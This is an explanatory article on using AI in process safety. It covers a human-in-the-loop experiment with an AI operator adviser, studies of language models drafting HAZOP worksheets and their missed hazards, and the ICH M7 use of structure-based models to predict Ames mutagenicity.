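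The Bayesian network gives a failure rate with advice of 2 per cent for the first fault, 9 per cent for the second and 69 per cent for the third. The usual allowance of 1 operator failure in 10 is close to the rate for the second fault but would be far too low for the third, although experienced operators would surely do better than students with an hour of training.

### Workload

The researchers conclude that the adviser can reduce cognitive workload, but their evidence is thin. Volunteers filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The overall score did not differ between the groups. Frustration was significantly lower with advice, but testing six independent ratings at the 5 per cent level produces at least one significant result by chance about a quarter of the time.

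Heart rates were also lower with advice, but the difference was borderline significant in one statistical test (p = 0.05) and not significant in another (p = 0.09), and the data covered only 31 people. Less frustration is a plausible benefit because the adviser saved people from searching through procedures, but it is not the same as less work.

### Two measures of situation awareness

The researchers measured situation awareness in two ways. After each fault, volunteers filled in a questionnaire called SART, which asked them to rate things such as how complex the situation was and how much attention they had to spare. The groups' ratings did not differ. During each fault, the researchers also asked three questions aloud, a method called SPAM, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The group with AI advice scored significantly worse overall and on two of the three questions.

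Self-ratings are a weak guide to awareness, because people don't know what they have missed. The spoken questions should be better, but the two groups were asked different ones. The first question asked people without advice which of two alarms they should verify first, and why, while people with advice were asked "What is the AI decision support system about?" The second question also had a separate version for people with advice, about whether the suggestion was clear. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that most people heard the first question around the sixth minute, but people with advice heard it as early as the second minute, when they had seen much less of the fault.

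The third question was what would change in the system now that the volunteer had acted, and why. It is the fairest test because its wording was the same for everyone. Volunteers with advice scored significantly lower on it, so the loss of understanding is probably real. But the scorers knew which group each volunteer was in, because they had to choose which version of the earlier questions to ask.

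Over-reliance could explain a low score on that question, but operators using the adviser may also have understood the fault less because they had read less about it. The written procedures cover troubleshooting, control and then evaluation, which tells operators what to look for after they act. The adviser gave only the necessary actions. If reading less caused the low score, adding one line to each recommendation about what should happen next might recover much of the loss.

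When the researchers added the questionnaires to one of their models in the 2025 analysis, self-rated awareness strongly predicted failure, but the spoken-question score was dropped as uninformative. Yet the advised group had looked worse on the spoken questions and no different in self-rated awareness. One likely reason the self-ratings predicted failure is that people gave them after the scenario, when many knew how it had gone.

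Abbas and colleagues report in their abstract and conclusion that the adviser increased situation awareness, but in their discussion of the results they describe it as lower. The data they present support the discussion.

### Over-reliance and its opposite

Many of the volunteers with an adviser did not rely on it at all. According to the account of the sessions, many preferred the written procedures on the screen, and some turned to the adviser only when they saw they had no time to read them. Several did not notice its suggestion immediately. Others followed both sources at once, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the adviser. Some who followed the adviser skipped crucial steps and failed to solve the problem.

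The group average therefore mixes people who followed the advice closely with people who ignored it. Abbas and colleagues examined this using eye-tracking data for six of the volunteers. Those with more industry experience tended to choose the written procedures, while those with the least followed the adviser. This is the pattern that worried Dow's Brian Ashcraft, although six people are too few to establish it. The study also found that volunteers who acknowledged the advice more often scored higher on the spoken questions. Over-reliance would be expected to lower scores, but two of the questions were about the advice, which gave an advantage to those who had been reading it.

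Neither analysis could separate trust from over-trust, because automation bias shows only when the advice is wrong. When the advice is right, someone who checks it and someone who obeys it without thinking make the same move. Abbas and colleagues treated the adviser's values as optimal and judged volunteers partly by how closely they followed them. The adviser came closest to a wrong recommendation in the second fault, when it first attributed the fault to the automatic control and corrected itself about ten seconds later. Following the first suggestion did no harm.

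### Measuring whether people catch a wrong recommendation

An experiment on this would have to include a small amount of wrong advice. Operators should first use a reliable adviser for several sessions, long enough to form habits. The adviser should then occasionally fail in realistic ways. It could recommend 2 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour when the tank needs more than 4, which anyone watching the pressure graph could notice. It could misdiagnose the fault because a transmitter has frozen, which operators could discover only by checking a second instrument. Or it could give no advice while a fault develops.

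The main result would be the share of wrong recommendations that operators reject before the plant reaches a dangerous limit. The share of correct recommendations that they reject matters as well, because an operator who refuses everything catches every error. Signal detection theory combines the two:

d′ = z(share of wrong advice rejected) − z(share of right advice rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. An operator who rejects 60 per cent of the wrong advice and 10 per cent of the right advice scores 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53. One who rejects 90 per cent of the wrong advice but also 60 per cent of the right advice scores 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. The second operator catches more errors but is worse at telling good advice from bad.

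The catch rate also determines how reliable an adviser has to be. For the second fault, the Bayesian network gives a success rate of 0.86 without advice and 0.91 with it. If operators who receive wrong advice succeed only 30 per cent of the time, the adviser does more harm than good once it is wrong in more than about 8 per cent of faults, since 0.05 / (0.91 − 0.30) = 0.08. If they succeed 60 per cent of the time, the limit rises to 16 per cent.

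A new experiment would need at least three groups. The first would work without advice, to show how often people get the diagnosis wrong on their own. The second would see recommendations immediately. The third would see them only after recording their own diagnosis, which adapts Amazu and colleagues' recommendation that operators use their own judgement first. Recording a diagnosis would take up some of the 200 seconds that the adviser saved on the second fault, and the experiment would show whether the extra checking was worth the time.

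All groups should answer the same awareness questions at the same minute, and researchers should check the answers against the plant's data. For example, they could ask whether the tank pressure is rising or falling, because scoring the reply takes no judgement. The order of the faults should also vary, since everyone in the Turin experiment faced the hardest fault last, after practising on the other two.

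The main obstacle is recruiting enough operators. After catching one bad recommendation, an operator becomes suspicious, so each person gives only one or two unbiased observations. If 90 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of another catch the error, the experiment needs about 60 operators in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 20 in each, roughly the size of the groups in Turin, it could reliably detect only a difference as large as 90 versus 50 per cent. A single plant does not employ enough control room operators for this, but a simulator vendor or a regulator could run the same test at several sites and pool the results.

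## Language models in hazard and operability studies

The volunteers in Turin had an alarm and a written procedure for each fault because somebody had anticipated it. In a working plant, people do much of this work in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Imperial Chemical Industries, a British company, developed the method in the 1960s, according to *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026), a literature review. Its use spread after the 1974 disaster at Flixborough in England, which killed 28 people, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's guide to the method.

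A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) can occupy half a dozen specialists for weeks and mainly produces a very long table. Language models such as ChatGPT can fill in such a table in minutes. Researchers have tested the results since 2023, mostly on models that are now old. They can count the wrong rows in a model's table fairly easily, but finding omissions is much harder.

### One row by hand

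For each section of the plant, the team combines guide words such as "no" and "less" with quantities such as flow and pressure. Every combination that makes sense is a deviation to discuss.

For example, the methanol tank from the Turin experiment needs nitrogen to replace the liquid pumped out. The guide word is "no" and the quantity is nitrogen flow.

| Column | Entry | What the team has to find out |
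|---|---|---|
| Section | Methanol tank and its nitrogen line | What else the same nitrogen supply feeds |
| Deviation | No nitrogen flow | Whether the pump is always running when this matters |
| Cause | Control valve fails closed | Which way this valve moves when it loses power |
| Consequence | Pressure falls, and the tank buckles inwards or sucks in air, which forms a flammable mixture | How much vacuum this tank can take, and how soon it gets there |
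| Safeguard | Low-pressure alarm, after which the operator starts the backup supply | Whether the operator has time |
| Action | Fit a switch that stops the pump at low pressure | Who will do it, and what the reactor does without methanol |

A language model can write the middle column from general knowledge. The right-hand column contains questions about this plant, and the answers can show that the row is wrong. Suppose the gas space in the tank is 20 cubic metres, at atmospheric pressure, and the pump draws 4 cubic metres an hour. Three minutes after the nitrogen stops, the pump has removed 0.2 cubic metres of liquid, so the gas has expanded by 1 per cent and its pressure has dropped by about 1 kilopascal. Many storage tanks cannot safely withstand that much vacuum. The backup supply takes two minutes to start, which leaves the operator about one minute to notice the alarm and act. Purdue's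 course on protection layers calls for about 20 minutes.

The cause column also needs checking. If the valve sticks, the alarm sounds, but a frozen pressure transmitter would keep it from sounding, so that cause needs its own row with other safeguards. *Automated HAZOP from STID and Simulation*, which documents a HAZOP tool from the Norwegian energy company Equinor, tells the team to confirm that each safeguard is independent, specific, effective, auditable and available. The alarm is not effective against a stuck valve because there is too little time to respond, and it is neither effective nor independent when the transmitter freezes.

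### Models working alone

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (*Safety Science*, February 2026), Lee, Park and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same prompt and the same piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows a plant's pipes, valves and instruments. Each model produced a worksheet dozens of pages long, and the researchers compared it with one that experts had prepared. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so the results describe models of roughly that generation.

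All four worksheets scored above 86 per cent for similarity to the experts' version, but only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios were semantically valid, meaning roughly that they made sense as accounts of what could go wrong.

The two results are compatible because a row can score high on similarity and still be wrong. The similarity score, F1, is 2pr/(p + r), where p is the share of the model's output that matches the reference and r is the share of the reference that the output covers. Suppose the experts wrote "control valve fails closed, nitrogen stops, tank pressure falls" and a model wrote "control valve fails open, nitrogen stops, tank pressure falls". Eight of the nine words match, so the word-based F1 would be 89 per cent. But the model's row contradicts itself, because an open valve lets nitrogen in.

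Gemini produced the most scenarios, 34.3 per worksheet. At the validity rates in the study, about 7 to 13 would be sound and the rest would need correcting or deleting. Llama cost about one US cent per worksheet, so nearly all the expense of using such a draft comes from the time specialists spend sorting it. However, the study used one drawing and one standard prompt, and the researchers expect better prompts and specialised training to help.

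*AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, tries the first of these remedies on a portable system for producing water. The researchers split the task into steps, had the model write out its reasoning and showed it worked examples. Experts on the system then reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. The researchers had set out to explore automation, but they conclude that the tools can help in some parts of an assessment and call for caution in others.

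*Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026), presented at a workshop at the Technical University of Denmark, describes a multi-step workflow that generates about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. Liang and Sin compared several models and workflows using expert opinion, because few industrial worksheets are available to score against. If a team of six spends three minutes on each row, checking the draft takes ten hours of meetings, or 60 hours of specialists' time. The models are not named in this abstract or in Fulford's, so it is hard to say whether either study improves on Lee's results.

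Models working alone have also struggled to connect one part of a system to another. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini apply two methods designed to analyse such connections. Both models failed to use systems thinking and did not follow up on their own earlier answers. This is a serious weakness in a HAZOP because a fault in one section may cause damage in another. At Longford, where Esso never held the HAZOP it had budgeted for, liquid in an absorber led to a broken heat exchanger several steps away.

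### Why procedures make weak safeguards

Lee and colleagues also found that the models' proposed safeguards relied heavily on procedures, which work only if somebody knows them, notices that they apply, has time and carries them out correctly. An engineered safeguard, such as a relief valve or an automatic shutdown, doesn't depend on anyone acting at the moment of danger, but it does need maintenance, as the worn level switch at Texas City showed.

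An operator's response is usually assumed to be ten times as likely to fail as a relief valve. Procedures also fail together when the same person carries them out. Suppose the nitrogen valve fails once in ten years, on a larger tank that leaves the operator 20 minutes to respond. A draft lists three safeguards: the operator answers the alarm, checks the tank every hour and follows the emergency instructions. Counting each as failing 1 time in 10 gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ accidents a year. Under the method taught in Purdue's course, the operator counts only once, so the correct figure is 0.01 a year, a hundred times higher. Adding an automatic pump trip that fails 1 time in 100 would reduce the frequency to the draft's figure of 10⁻⁴ a year.

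The models may favour procedures because procedures suit any plant. Advice to inspect a valve every month requires no knowledge of the drawing, whereas specifying a pump trip requires knowing which pump, which instrument and what happens downstream. Models can also suggest engineered safeguards. Refining India (2025) describes an assistant, hpad AI companion, that applied the guide word "less" to an acrylic resin process and suggested duplicate flow meters, flow alarms, automatic shutdown and better control algorithms. These are stronger kinds of safeguard than procedures, but the same list would fit almost any flow in any factory, so someone still has to choose one and work out its side effects.

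### Newer models, tested on cars

No comparable score seems to exist for newer models on a chemical plant. The closest test is about cars. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 3,000 hazard cases from industrial projects, all involving a vehicle that applies drive force when it should not, in varying traffic, weather and road layouts. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

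The models were very good at naming who was at risk, mostly scoring above 0.9 out of 1. A language model judged whether the hazardous event followed logically from the particular traffic situation, and the best score was 0.20. The judge's scores agreed closely with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs.

The models also graded risk poorly. The grade depends on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still avoid the harm. GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 0.261 on a version of F1 that gives rare grades the same weight as common ones. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their grades worse. When they did so, they graded 41.0 per cent of the cases that need special safety measures as needing none, up from 14.9 per cent.

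These figures do not transfer directly to refineries, since a HAZOP covers many kinds of failure and this test covered only one. But they suggest that newer models still produce the kind of plausible but unsound accounts that Lee and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues found that the main errors in describing hazards came from models leaving out important details of the situation.

### Wrong rows and missing rows

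Suppose a language model's draft lists compressor failure as a cause of nitrogen loss at a plant that gets its nitrogen from a liquid nitrogen tank. An engineer who knows the site will see the mistake at once, and one who doesn't know it can find the mistake by checking the drawing. An invented cause wastes time, but reviewers can see it in the draft and question it.

When a language model leaves out a scenario, the reviewer has no text to question. Sujan, Slater and Crumpton, in *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, asked Google Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, to list the steps of an emergency CT scan in an English hospital, from the request to the report. Bard listed eight reasonable steps but left out moving the patient from the emergency department to the scanner. The analyst noticed the gap, and another prompt produced three more steps. This gap was easy to notice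 because one of the researchers already knew how emergency scans work, and a patient clearly has to get to the scanner. A missing cause of low nitrogen flow would be much less obvious.

The validity figure in Lee's study is a form of precision, the share of scenarios in the table that are sound. A team can calculate it for any draft by checking each scenario. Recall is the share of all real scenarios that the table includes, and nobody knows how many real scenarios exist. Researchers can use an expert worksheet as a substitute for the full list, but the score then leaves out any hazard the experts missed. Three HAZOPs at Texas City, for example, failed to identify the overflow that later killed 15 people.

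Software can prevent some omissions in a language model's hazard analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding commands that become dangerous when a controller gives them wrongly, withholds them, mistimes them or holds them for the wrong length of time. The program creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of error, and the language model must fill each slot with an unsafe action or a reason why none applies.

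A HAZOP has a similar grid. Ten sections, five quantities and four guide words make 200 slots, and a blank slot is easy to see. However, the grid does not reveal every omission. In the STPA tool, the model lists the controllers, so a controller it omits gets no slots. In a HAZOP, a slot can hold any number of causes, so a reviewer who sees a row about a stuck valve may not notice that a row about a frozen transmitter is missing.

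Stronger models seem to leave out less. Tetteh and colleagues had models analyse the tool's own design and counted how many of its 29 safety principles they recovered. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 26, and a weaker pair recovered 15. A program did the counting by searching for particular wording, and the researchers had written the principles themselves, so the test is better evidence of the difference between the models than of how much either pair would miss in a plant.

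### When careful collaboration beat the experts

Some of the earliest research is also the most encouraging. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) had an analyst question ChatGPT about a simple system and use the answers to prompt further ideas. They judged that this could be useful.

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of using ChatGPT for systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). The researchers tested them on an automatic emergency brake and an electricity demand management system, for which human experts had already published analyses. In the first approach, they asked for the whole analysis in a single request. ChatGPT found some unsafe actions that the experts had not listed but missed some that they had. In the second, the researchers led it through the method step by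 step without questioning its answers. In the third, specialists examined each answer, added their own knowledge and decided what to ask next.

Both step-by-step arrangements found everything in the experts' lists and more. The third did best but also took the most time and skill. Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, likewise built expert review into every round when using ChatGPT to analyse machinery risks.

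In the third arrangement, specialists spent additional hours on a system that others had already analysed, and no group spent the same additional hours without ChatGPT, so some of the gain may come from a second look by capable people. Qi and colleagues also judged which answers were correct, although two independent expert teams checked the results. Even so, the study is reasonable evidence that a 2023 model could add to an expert analysis when specialists did much of the work.

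The same study tested how a question's wording affects the answers. A prompt built on STPA's own terms raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points over a plain question. But with that prompt, ChatGPT correctly identified on average 1.5 fewer unsafe actions per command than with a general prompt that gave it a role and some instructions. Qi and colleagues suggest that the narrower prompt made the answers more conservative. A company that tunes its tool until reviewers stop finding mistakes may be making it miss more unsafe actions, which reviewers can't see in its answers.

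### Reviewing a table and building one

When a team builds a row, the chair asks what could stop the nitrogen, and the operator, the instrument engineer and the maintenance fitter each have to search their memory. When the team reviews a row, the chair asks whether the entry is right, and people can say yes without considering what is missing. At Longford, a maintenance fitter knew that the cold vessel was dangerous. Asking what could go wrong might have drawn that out, but asking for approval of a finished table probably would not have.

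Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, describes four ways in which a finished draft weakens a reviewer. The draft influences which kinds of failure the reviewer considers relevant. Checking it takes time that could go into looking for gaps. A reviewer who thinks of something new may doubt the idea because it is not in the draft. Managers who see a table produced in minutes shorten the schedule.

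Siddique turns this into a formula for the share of hazards found:

Q = m + (1 − m) · s · h

Here m is the share the model finds, h is the share one person would find alone, and s is the fraction of that person's ability that survives the review. With m at 0.65, h at 0.85 and s at 0.10, Q is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.68. The person would have done better without the draft. Siddique calculates other arrangements on similar assumptions:

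| Arrangement | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 85% |
| Model drafts, one person reviews | 68% |
| Model only formats and cross-references | 84% |
| Three people and a model work separately, then combine | 88% |
| One person works first, then the model suggests additions | 90% |

Siddique chose these inputs as plausible values, and nobody has measured them in hazard studies. The value of s looks too pessimistic, because it implies that someone with 30 per cent of the time for exploring finds only 30 per cent as much, but people usually find the obvious hazards first. The conclusion still holds under a milder assumption. With the other values unchanged, the draft helps only if reviewers keep at least two-thirds of their ability. If s stays at 0.10, the model has to find about 84 per cent of the hazards by itself for the draft to do no harm. Siddique gives this threshold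 as 74 per cent, which does not follow from the formula.

The 88 per cent also needs careful interpretation, because that arrangement uses three people and the baseline uses one. By the same formula, the three people would reach almost exactly 88 per cent without the model. The table therefore gives good reason to have the specialists think first, but less reason to expect much from the model.

### Dividing the work

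A model is probably safest to use as a check after the team has finished. The specialists fill in the causes and consequences from the drawings, and the model then proposes additions. Judging by Lee's figures, many of these will be wrong, but the team will be checking a short list against a plant it has just discussed in detail.

If the model does its first pass without seeing the team's table, the overlap gives a rough estimate of how many scenarios both have missed. Suppose the team has 40 sound scenarios and the model has 30, with 24 in common. The model has found 24 of the team's 40, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all scenarios, the total is 30 / 0.6 = 50. Together they have 46, so about four are missing. The true number is higher if the team and the model tend to overlook the same things. The model can then see the table in a second pass and look for gaps in particular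 rows.

Companies will also want drafts beforehand, because that is where they save time. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026) describes a platform on which AI agents draft sections, deviations and safeguards. An ordinary program looks up the risk grade in a fixed matrix, and each entry keeps the label "proposed" until a HAZOP team accepts it. Equinor's tool simulates equipment failures, such as a compressor trip, so that reviewers can compare the consequence listed in a row with calculated pressures and temperatures. It also requires a competent team to verify the result. Fraunhofer IIS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* recommends an engineer-led workflow with checkpoints instead of a single request for a list.

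Labelling a language model's worksheet entries "proposed" does not stop people from approving 200 rows in an afternoon. A better draft would list only the sections, deviations and questions, and leave the cause and consequence columns empty. The specialists would still avoid the clerical work, but they would have to fill in those columns from their own knowledge. After the discussion, the team could open the model's answers and compare them with its own.

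Retrieving past incidents carries less risk, because a reviewer can open the original report. *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room* describes HAZOP.AI, which the consultancy Salus Technical first built in a five-day project in about 2023. The tool finds related incidents in a database, turns them into questions for the meeting and fills in part of a HAZOP table. Jamieson, who wrote the paper and founded the firm, reports that the tool still invented a small amount of content, such as failure modes that were not credible, however carefully the team adjusted the prompts. Users' main complaint was having to type in every piece of equipment.

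Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur (2024), in *Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools*, looked at 18 products and found only two that used AI. They noted that one of these, HAZOP.AI, was less accurate when the process differed from the examples supplied with the tool.

Retrieving incident reports could have helped at Texas City, where a search for overfilled towers before the 2003 HAZOP might have turned up the Milford Haven explosion and the automatic shutdown that HSE recommended after it. Retrieval can find only reported incidents, though, and nobody at Longford had reported the earlier loss of lean oil flow.

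Models can also take notes. Purdue University's *HAZOP Automation/Augmentation with AI*, a 2024 slide deck, suggests using AI to record and summarise the discussion, which frees the person who would otherwise type the notes. The team should still read each summary before moving on, because an omitted cause is as hard to spot in the minutes as in a draft.

A company can test whether its own staff find more hazards by reviewing a model's draft or by building the HAZOP table themselves. It would choose a plant with a well-tested HAZOP and a good incident record, remove ten known scenarios from the table, and give it to one team to review as though a model had drafted it. A second team, with equal experience and the same number of hours, would build the table from the drawings. If the reviewers restore four of the ten scenarios and the builders find eight, starting from a draft has led the reviewers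 to miss four more hazards, however much meeting time it saved.

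## Toxicity prediction: two models and an expert review

Toxicity predictions are easier to check than a HAZOP table, because a laboratory can test the chemical. The best-studied question is whether a chemical damages DNA. Since 2014 an international guideline for medicines, ICH M7, has let companies answer it with two computer models instead of a laboratory test, with an expert reviewing the results where necessary. *Improvement of quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) tools for predicting Ames mutagenicity* (Honma, Kitazawa and colleagues, 2018) describes ICH M7 as the first international guideline to accept such models in place of toxicological studies for human health.

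The guideline covers impurities, the traces of reactive ingredients and their by-products that can remain in finished tablets. A company often cannot isolate enough of an impurity to test it, and some impurities break down too quickly to test. Its chemists can usually work out the impurity's structure, though, which is the only input the models require.

### From structure to prediction

The models predict the result of the Ames test, in which laboratory staff expose bacteria to a chemical. The bacteria have a genetic defect that stops them from growing without a certain nutrient. Some mutations repair the defect, so the number of colonies that grow shows how often the DNA has changed. Under Japan's workplace safety rules, a chemical that at least doubles the number of colonies counts as a mutagen, a substance that causes mutations. Laboratories also run the test with an extract of rat liver,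 because the body can turn a harmless chemical into a reactive one.

A (quantitative) structure–activity relationship model, or (Q)SAR model, predicts such a result from the molecule's structure. One of the two main forms is the rule-based model, in which specialists write down structural alerts, which are groups of atoms known to cause toxic effects. One example is the epoxide, a strained ring of two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom that reacts easily with DNA. The program searches each new molecule for these alerts and for features that cancel their effect.

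A statistical model derives its own rules from past Ames results. It describes each molecule by numbers, such as its weight, how well it dissolves in fat, or whether it contains a certain fragment, and a machine-learning algorithm works out which of them go with positive results. A very simple version would calculate the probability of a positive result as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂))

Suppose x₁ is 1 if the molecule contains an epoxide, and x₂ is 1 if bulky groups shield the ring. With the invented weights b₀ = −2.5, b₁ = 3 and b₂ = −1.5, the probability is 8 per cent for a molecule with neither feature, 62 per cent for one with an exposed epoxide, and 27 per cent for one with a shielded epoxide. Real models use far more terms, and some are neural networks with no formula that a chemist could follow.

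A rule-based model misses any toxicity mechanism that nobody has written a rule for, and a statistical model misses any that is absent from its training data. The guideline requires one of each so that each can catch what the other misses. However, both are mostly based on the same public test results, so they can miss the same mechanisms.

### ICH M7 step by step

Drug regulators and the industry agree on common rules through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) Guideline on assessment and control of DNA reactive (mutagenic) impurities* (2023) contains the current procedure.

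1. The company lists the impurities it has found and those it can reasonably expect from the synthesis or from storage.
2. It searches for existing test data. A known mutagen that causes cancer goes into class 1, a known mutagen without cancer data into class 2, and a chemical with good evidence of being harmless in this respect into class 5.
3. If there are no data, it runs one rule-based and one statistical model.
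4. It classifies the impurity from the two results, with an expert's review if needed.

| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| Both models negative | Class 5: the company treats it as an ordinary impurity and does no test |
| At least one positive | Class 3: the company limits the dose or runs an Ames test, unless an expert can justify overruling the alert |
| Positive, but the drug itself has the same alert and tested negative | Class 4: the company treats it as an ordinary impurity |
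| One model cannot predict | An expert must find further support before the impurity can go into class 5 |

The guideline allows an expert to review any prediction, including a negative one, with a written rationale. An Ames test takes precedence over both the models and the expert, so a properly conducted negative test removes the concern. An expert cannot skip the models. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers* (2023) does not allow an expert to put an impurity into class 5 just by looking at its structure and seeing no alert.

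For classes 2 and 3, the usual limit is 1.5 micrograms a day over a lifetime. The calculation starts from the dose that gives tumours to half the animals in a study and assumes that risk falls in proportion to dose, so dividing the dose by 50,000 lowers the risk from one in two to one in 100,000. If the starting dose is 1.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, a 50-kilogram person would get 75 milligrams, and dividing that by 50,000 gives 1.5 micrograms. The European Medicines Agency calls the risk figure "highly hypothetical" and expects the true risk to be much lower.

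The limit is too loose for a few very potent groups, including the N-nitroso compounds, which need their own limits. A model that predicts only whether a compound is a mutagen does not indicate its potency. According to *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals* (Honma, 2025), the next revision of M7 will take the structure of these compounds into account when setting limits.

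A false positive leads the company to run an extra test or tighten its process. A false negative removes the 1.5-microgram limit, and the company need not test the impurity further unless a patient's daily dose of it exceeds 1 milligram. A patient could therefore take up to about 670 times the limit for a mutagen, although ordinary impurity rules and good manufacturing will often keep the amount much lower.

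### When the model should not answer

A model's applicability domain is the range of chemicals for which its predictions are reliable. A common way to measure it for models fitted by regression is leverage, which shows how far a new chemical lies from the training set:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

X is a table with one row for each training chemical, a column of ones, and a column for each descriptor (a number that describes the molecule). The vector x holds the same entries for the new chemical. A common warning limit is 3p/n, where p is the number of columns in X and n is the number of training chemicals.

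With a single descriptor, the formula reduces to

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x̄ is the average of the training values xᵢ. Suppose a model uses only fat solubility and has ten training chemicals, two at each of the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The average is 3, the sum in the denominator is 20, and the limit is 3 × 2 / 10 = 0.6. A new chemical at 4 has a leverage of 0.1 + 1/20 = 0.15, so it is inside the domain. A chemical at 7 has a leverage of 0.1 + 16/20 = 0.9, so it is outside. A chemical at 6 has a leverage of 0.55, so it is inside, although no training chemical was above 5.

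Leverage is most useful with several descriptors, because it detects unusual combinations of values. For example, molecular weight and fat solubility might have a correlation of 0.9 across 31 training chemicals. A molecule 1.5 standard deviations above average on both would have a leverage of 0.11, well below the limit of 0.29. An equally heavy molecule 1.5 standard deviations below average in fat solubility would have a leverage of 1.53, because no training chemical combines those two values, even though each is ordinary on its own.

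Leverage cannot detect a group of atoms that none of the descriptors represents, so software that predicts Ames test results often checks molecular fragments too. Amberg, Andaya and colleagues (2018), in *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results*, describe two impurities that a statistical model could not classify because its training set lacked their phosphorus group. The experts found two similar compounds with the same group, both negative in the Ames test, and classed the impurities as non-mutagenic.

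Such gaps are common. Among drugs approved in 2016 and 2017, 18 per cent of impurities had an out-of-domain result. Companies resolved 70 per cent of these with expert knowledge and 6 per cent with another model. They tested or limited 21 per cent and did nothing further about 3 per cent.

The European Medicines Agency considers it unlikely that a mutagenic structure would fall outside a model's domain, because chemists understand well how structure relates to DNA damage. Data that Amberg and colleagues collected from companies are less reassuring. Among chemicals that were outside the statistical model's domain and negative in the rule-based model, 11.8 per cent were mutagens, compared with 8.1 per cent where both models gave a clear negative. The share fell to 8.8 per cent when the statistical model also gave a probability below 0.2, so an out-of-domain result still contains some information.

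A model can perform poorly even on chemicals inside its applicability domain. *A local QSAR model based on the stability of nitrenium ions* reports tests on one company's aromatic amines, a family in which small changes in structure can decide whether a molecule is mutagenic. The rule-based program Derek Nexus gave a prediction for all of them but detected only 35 per cent of the mutagens, and its negative predictions were right 48 per cent of the time. A simpler model, based on the stability of a reactive intermediate, detected 75 per cent of the mutagens. The researchers built it to help experts review this family.

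### What a negative result is worth

A model's sensitivity is the share of mutagens it detects, and its specificity is the share of harmless chemicals it clears. Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 70 per cent and a specificity of 85 per cent screens 2,000 chemicals, of which 15 per cent, or 300, are mutagens. It would detect 210 mutagens, miss 90, and clear 1,445 of the 1,700 harmless chemicals. Its negative results would therefore be right in 1,445 of 1,535 cases, or 94 per cent. This is only 9 percentage points above the 85 per cent of chemicals that were harmless to begin with.

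Suppose a second model has the same error rates as the first, the two models' errors are independent, and a chemical is cleared only if both models predict it is negative. Of the chemicals the first model cleared, the second misses 30 per cent of the 90 mutagens, which leaves 27, and clears about 1,228 of the 1,445 harmless ones. Negative results are now right in 1,228 of 1,255 cases, or 98 per cent. However, there are more false alarms. Together the models flag 745 chemicals, nearly two-thirds of them harmless.

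If the second model makes exactly the same errors as the first, it clears the same 1,535 chemicals and the figure stays at 94 per cent. The benefit of a second model depends on how much the errors overlap, which can be estimated from the data of Amberg and colleagues. Companies ran both kinds of model on 15,886 of their own chemicals that they had already tested, and both models gave a clear answer for 10,083 of them.

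| Rule-based model | Statistical model | Chemicals | Mutagens among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,253 | 59.7% |
| Positive | Negative | 499 | 37.5% |
| Negative | Positive | 353 | 24.7% |
| Negative | Negative | 7,978 | 8.1% |

These rows contain about 1,670 mutagens. The rule-based models missed 44 per cent of them and the statistical models missed 50 per cent. About 650 mutagens were missed by both types of model, compared with the 370 or so expected if their errors were independent. The statistical models missed 88 per cent of the mutagens that the rule-based models missed.

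If a company had used only the rule-based model, 8.8 per cent of the chemicals it cleared would have been mutagens. Adding the statistical model reduced this to 8.1 per cent. That is a very small gain for a central requirement of the guideline, although the second model also helps the expert decide what to examine. The companies used several programs and pooled the results, so a particular pair of programs may do better. Some apparent misses will also be errors in the Ames test, whose results can differ between laboratories.

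The assumed sensitivity of 70 per cent is optimistic for new chemicals. The best evidence comes from the Ames/QSAR International Challenge, run by Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences. The institute had mostly unpublished test results for 12,140 chemicals that manufacturers had reported to the government. Between 2014 and 2017 it sent the structures in three batches to 12 software suppliers, which predicted the results with 17 tools. After each batch it disclosed the results so that the suppliers could improve their models. Most tools detected more than half of the mutagens, and all improved considerably.

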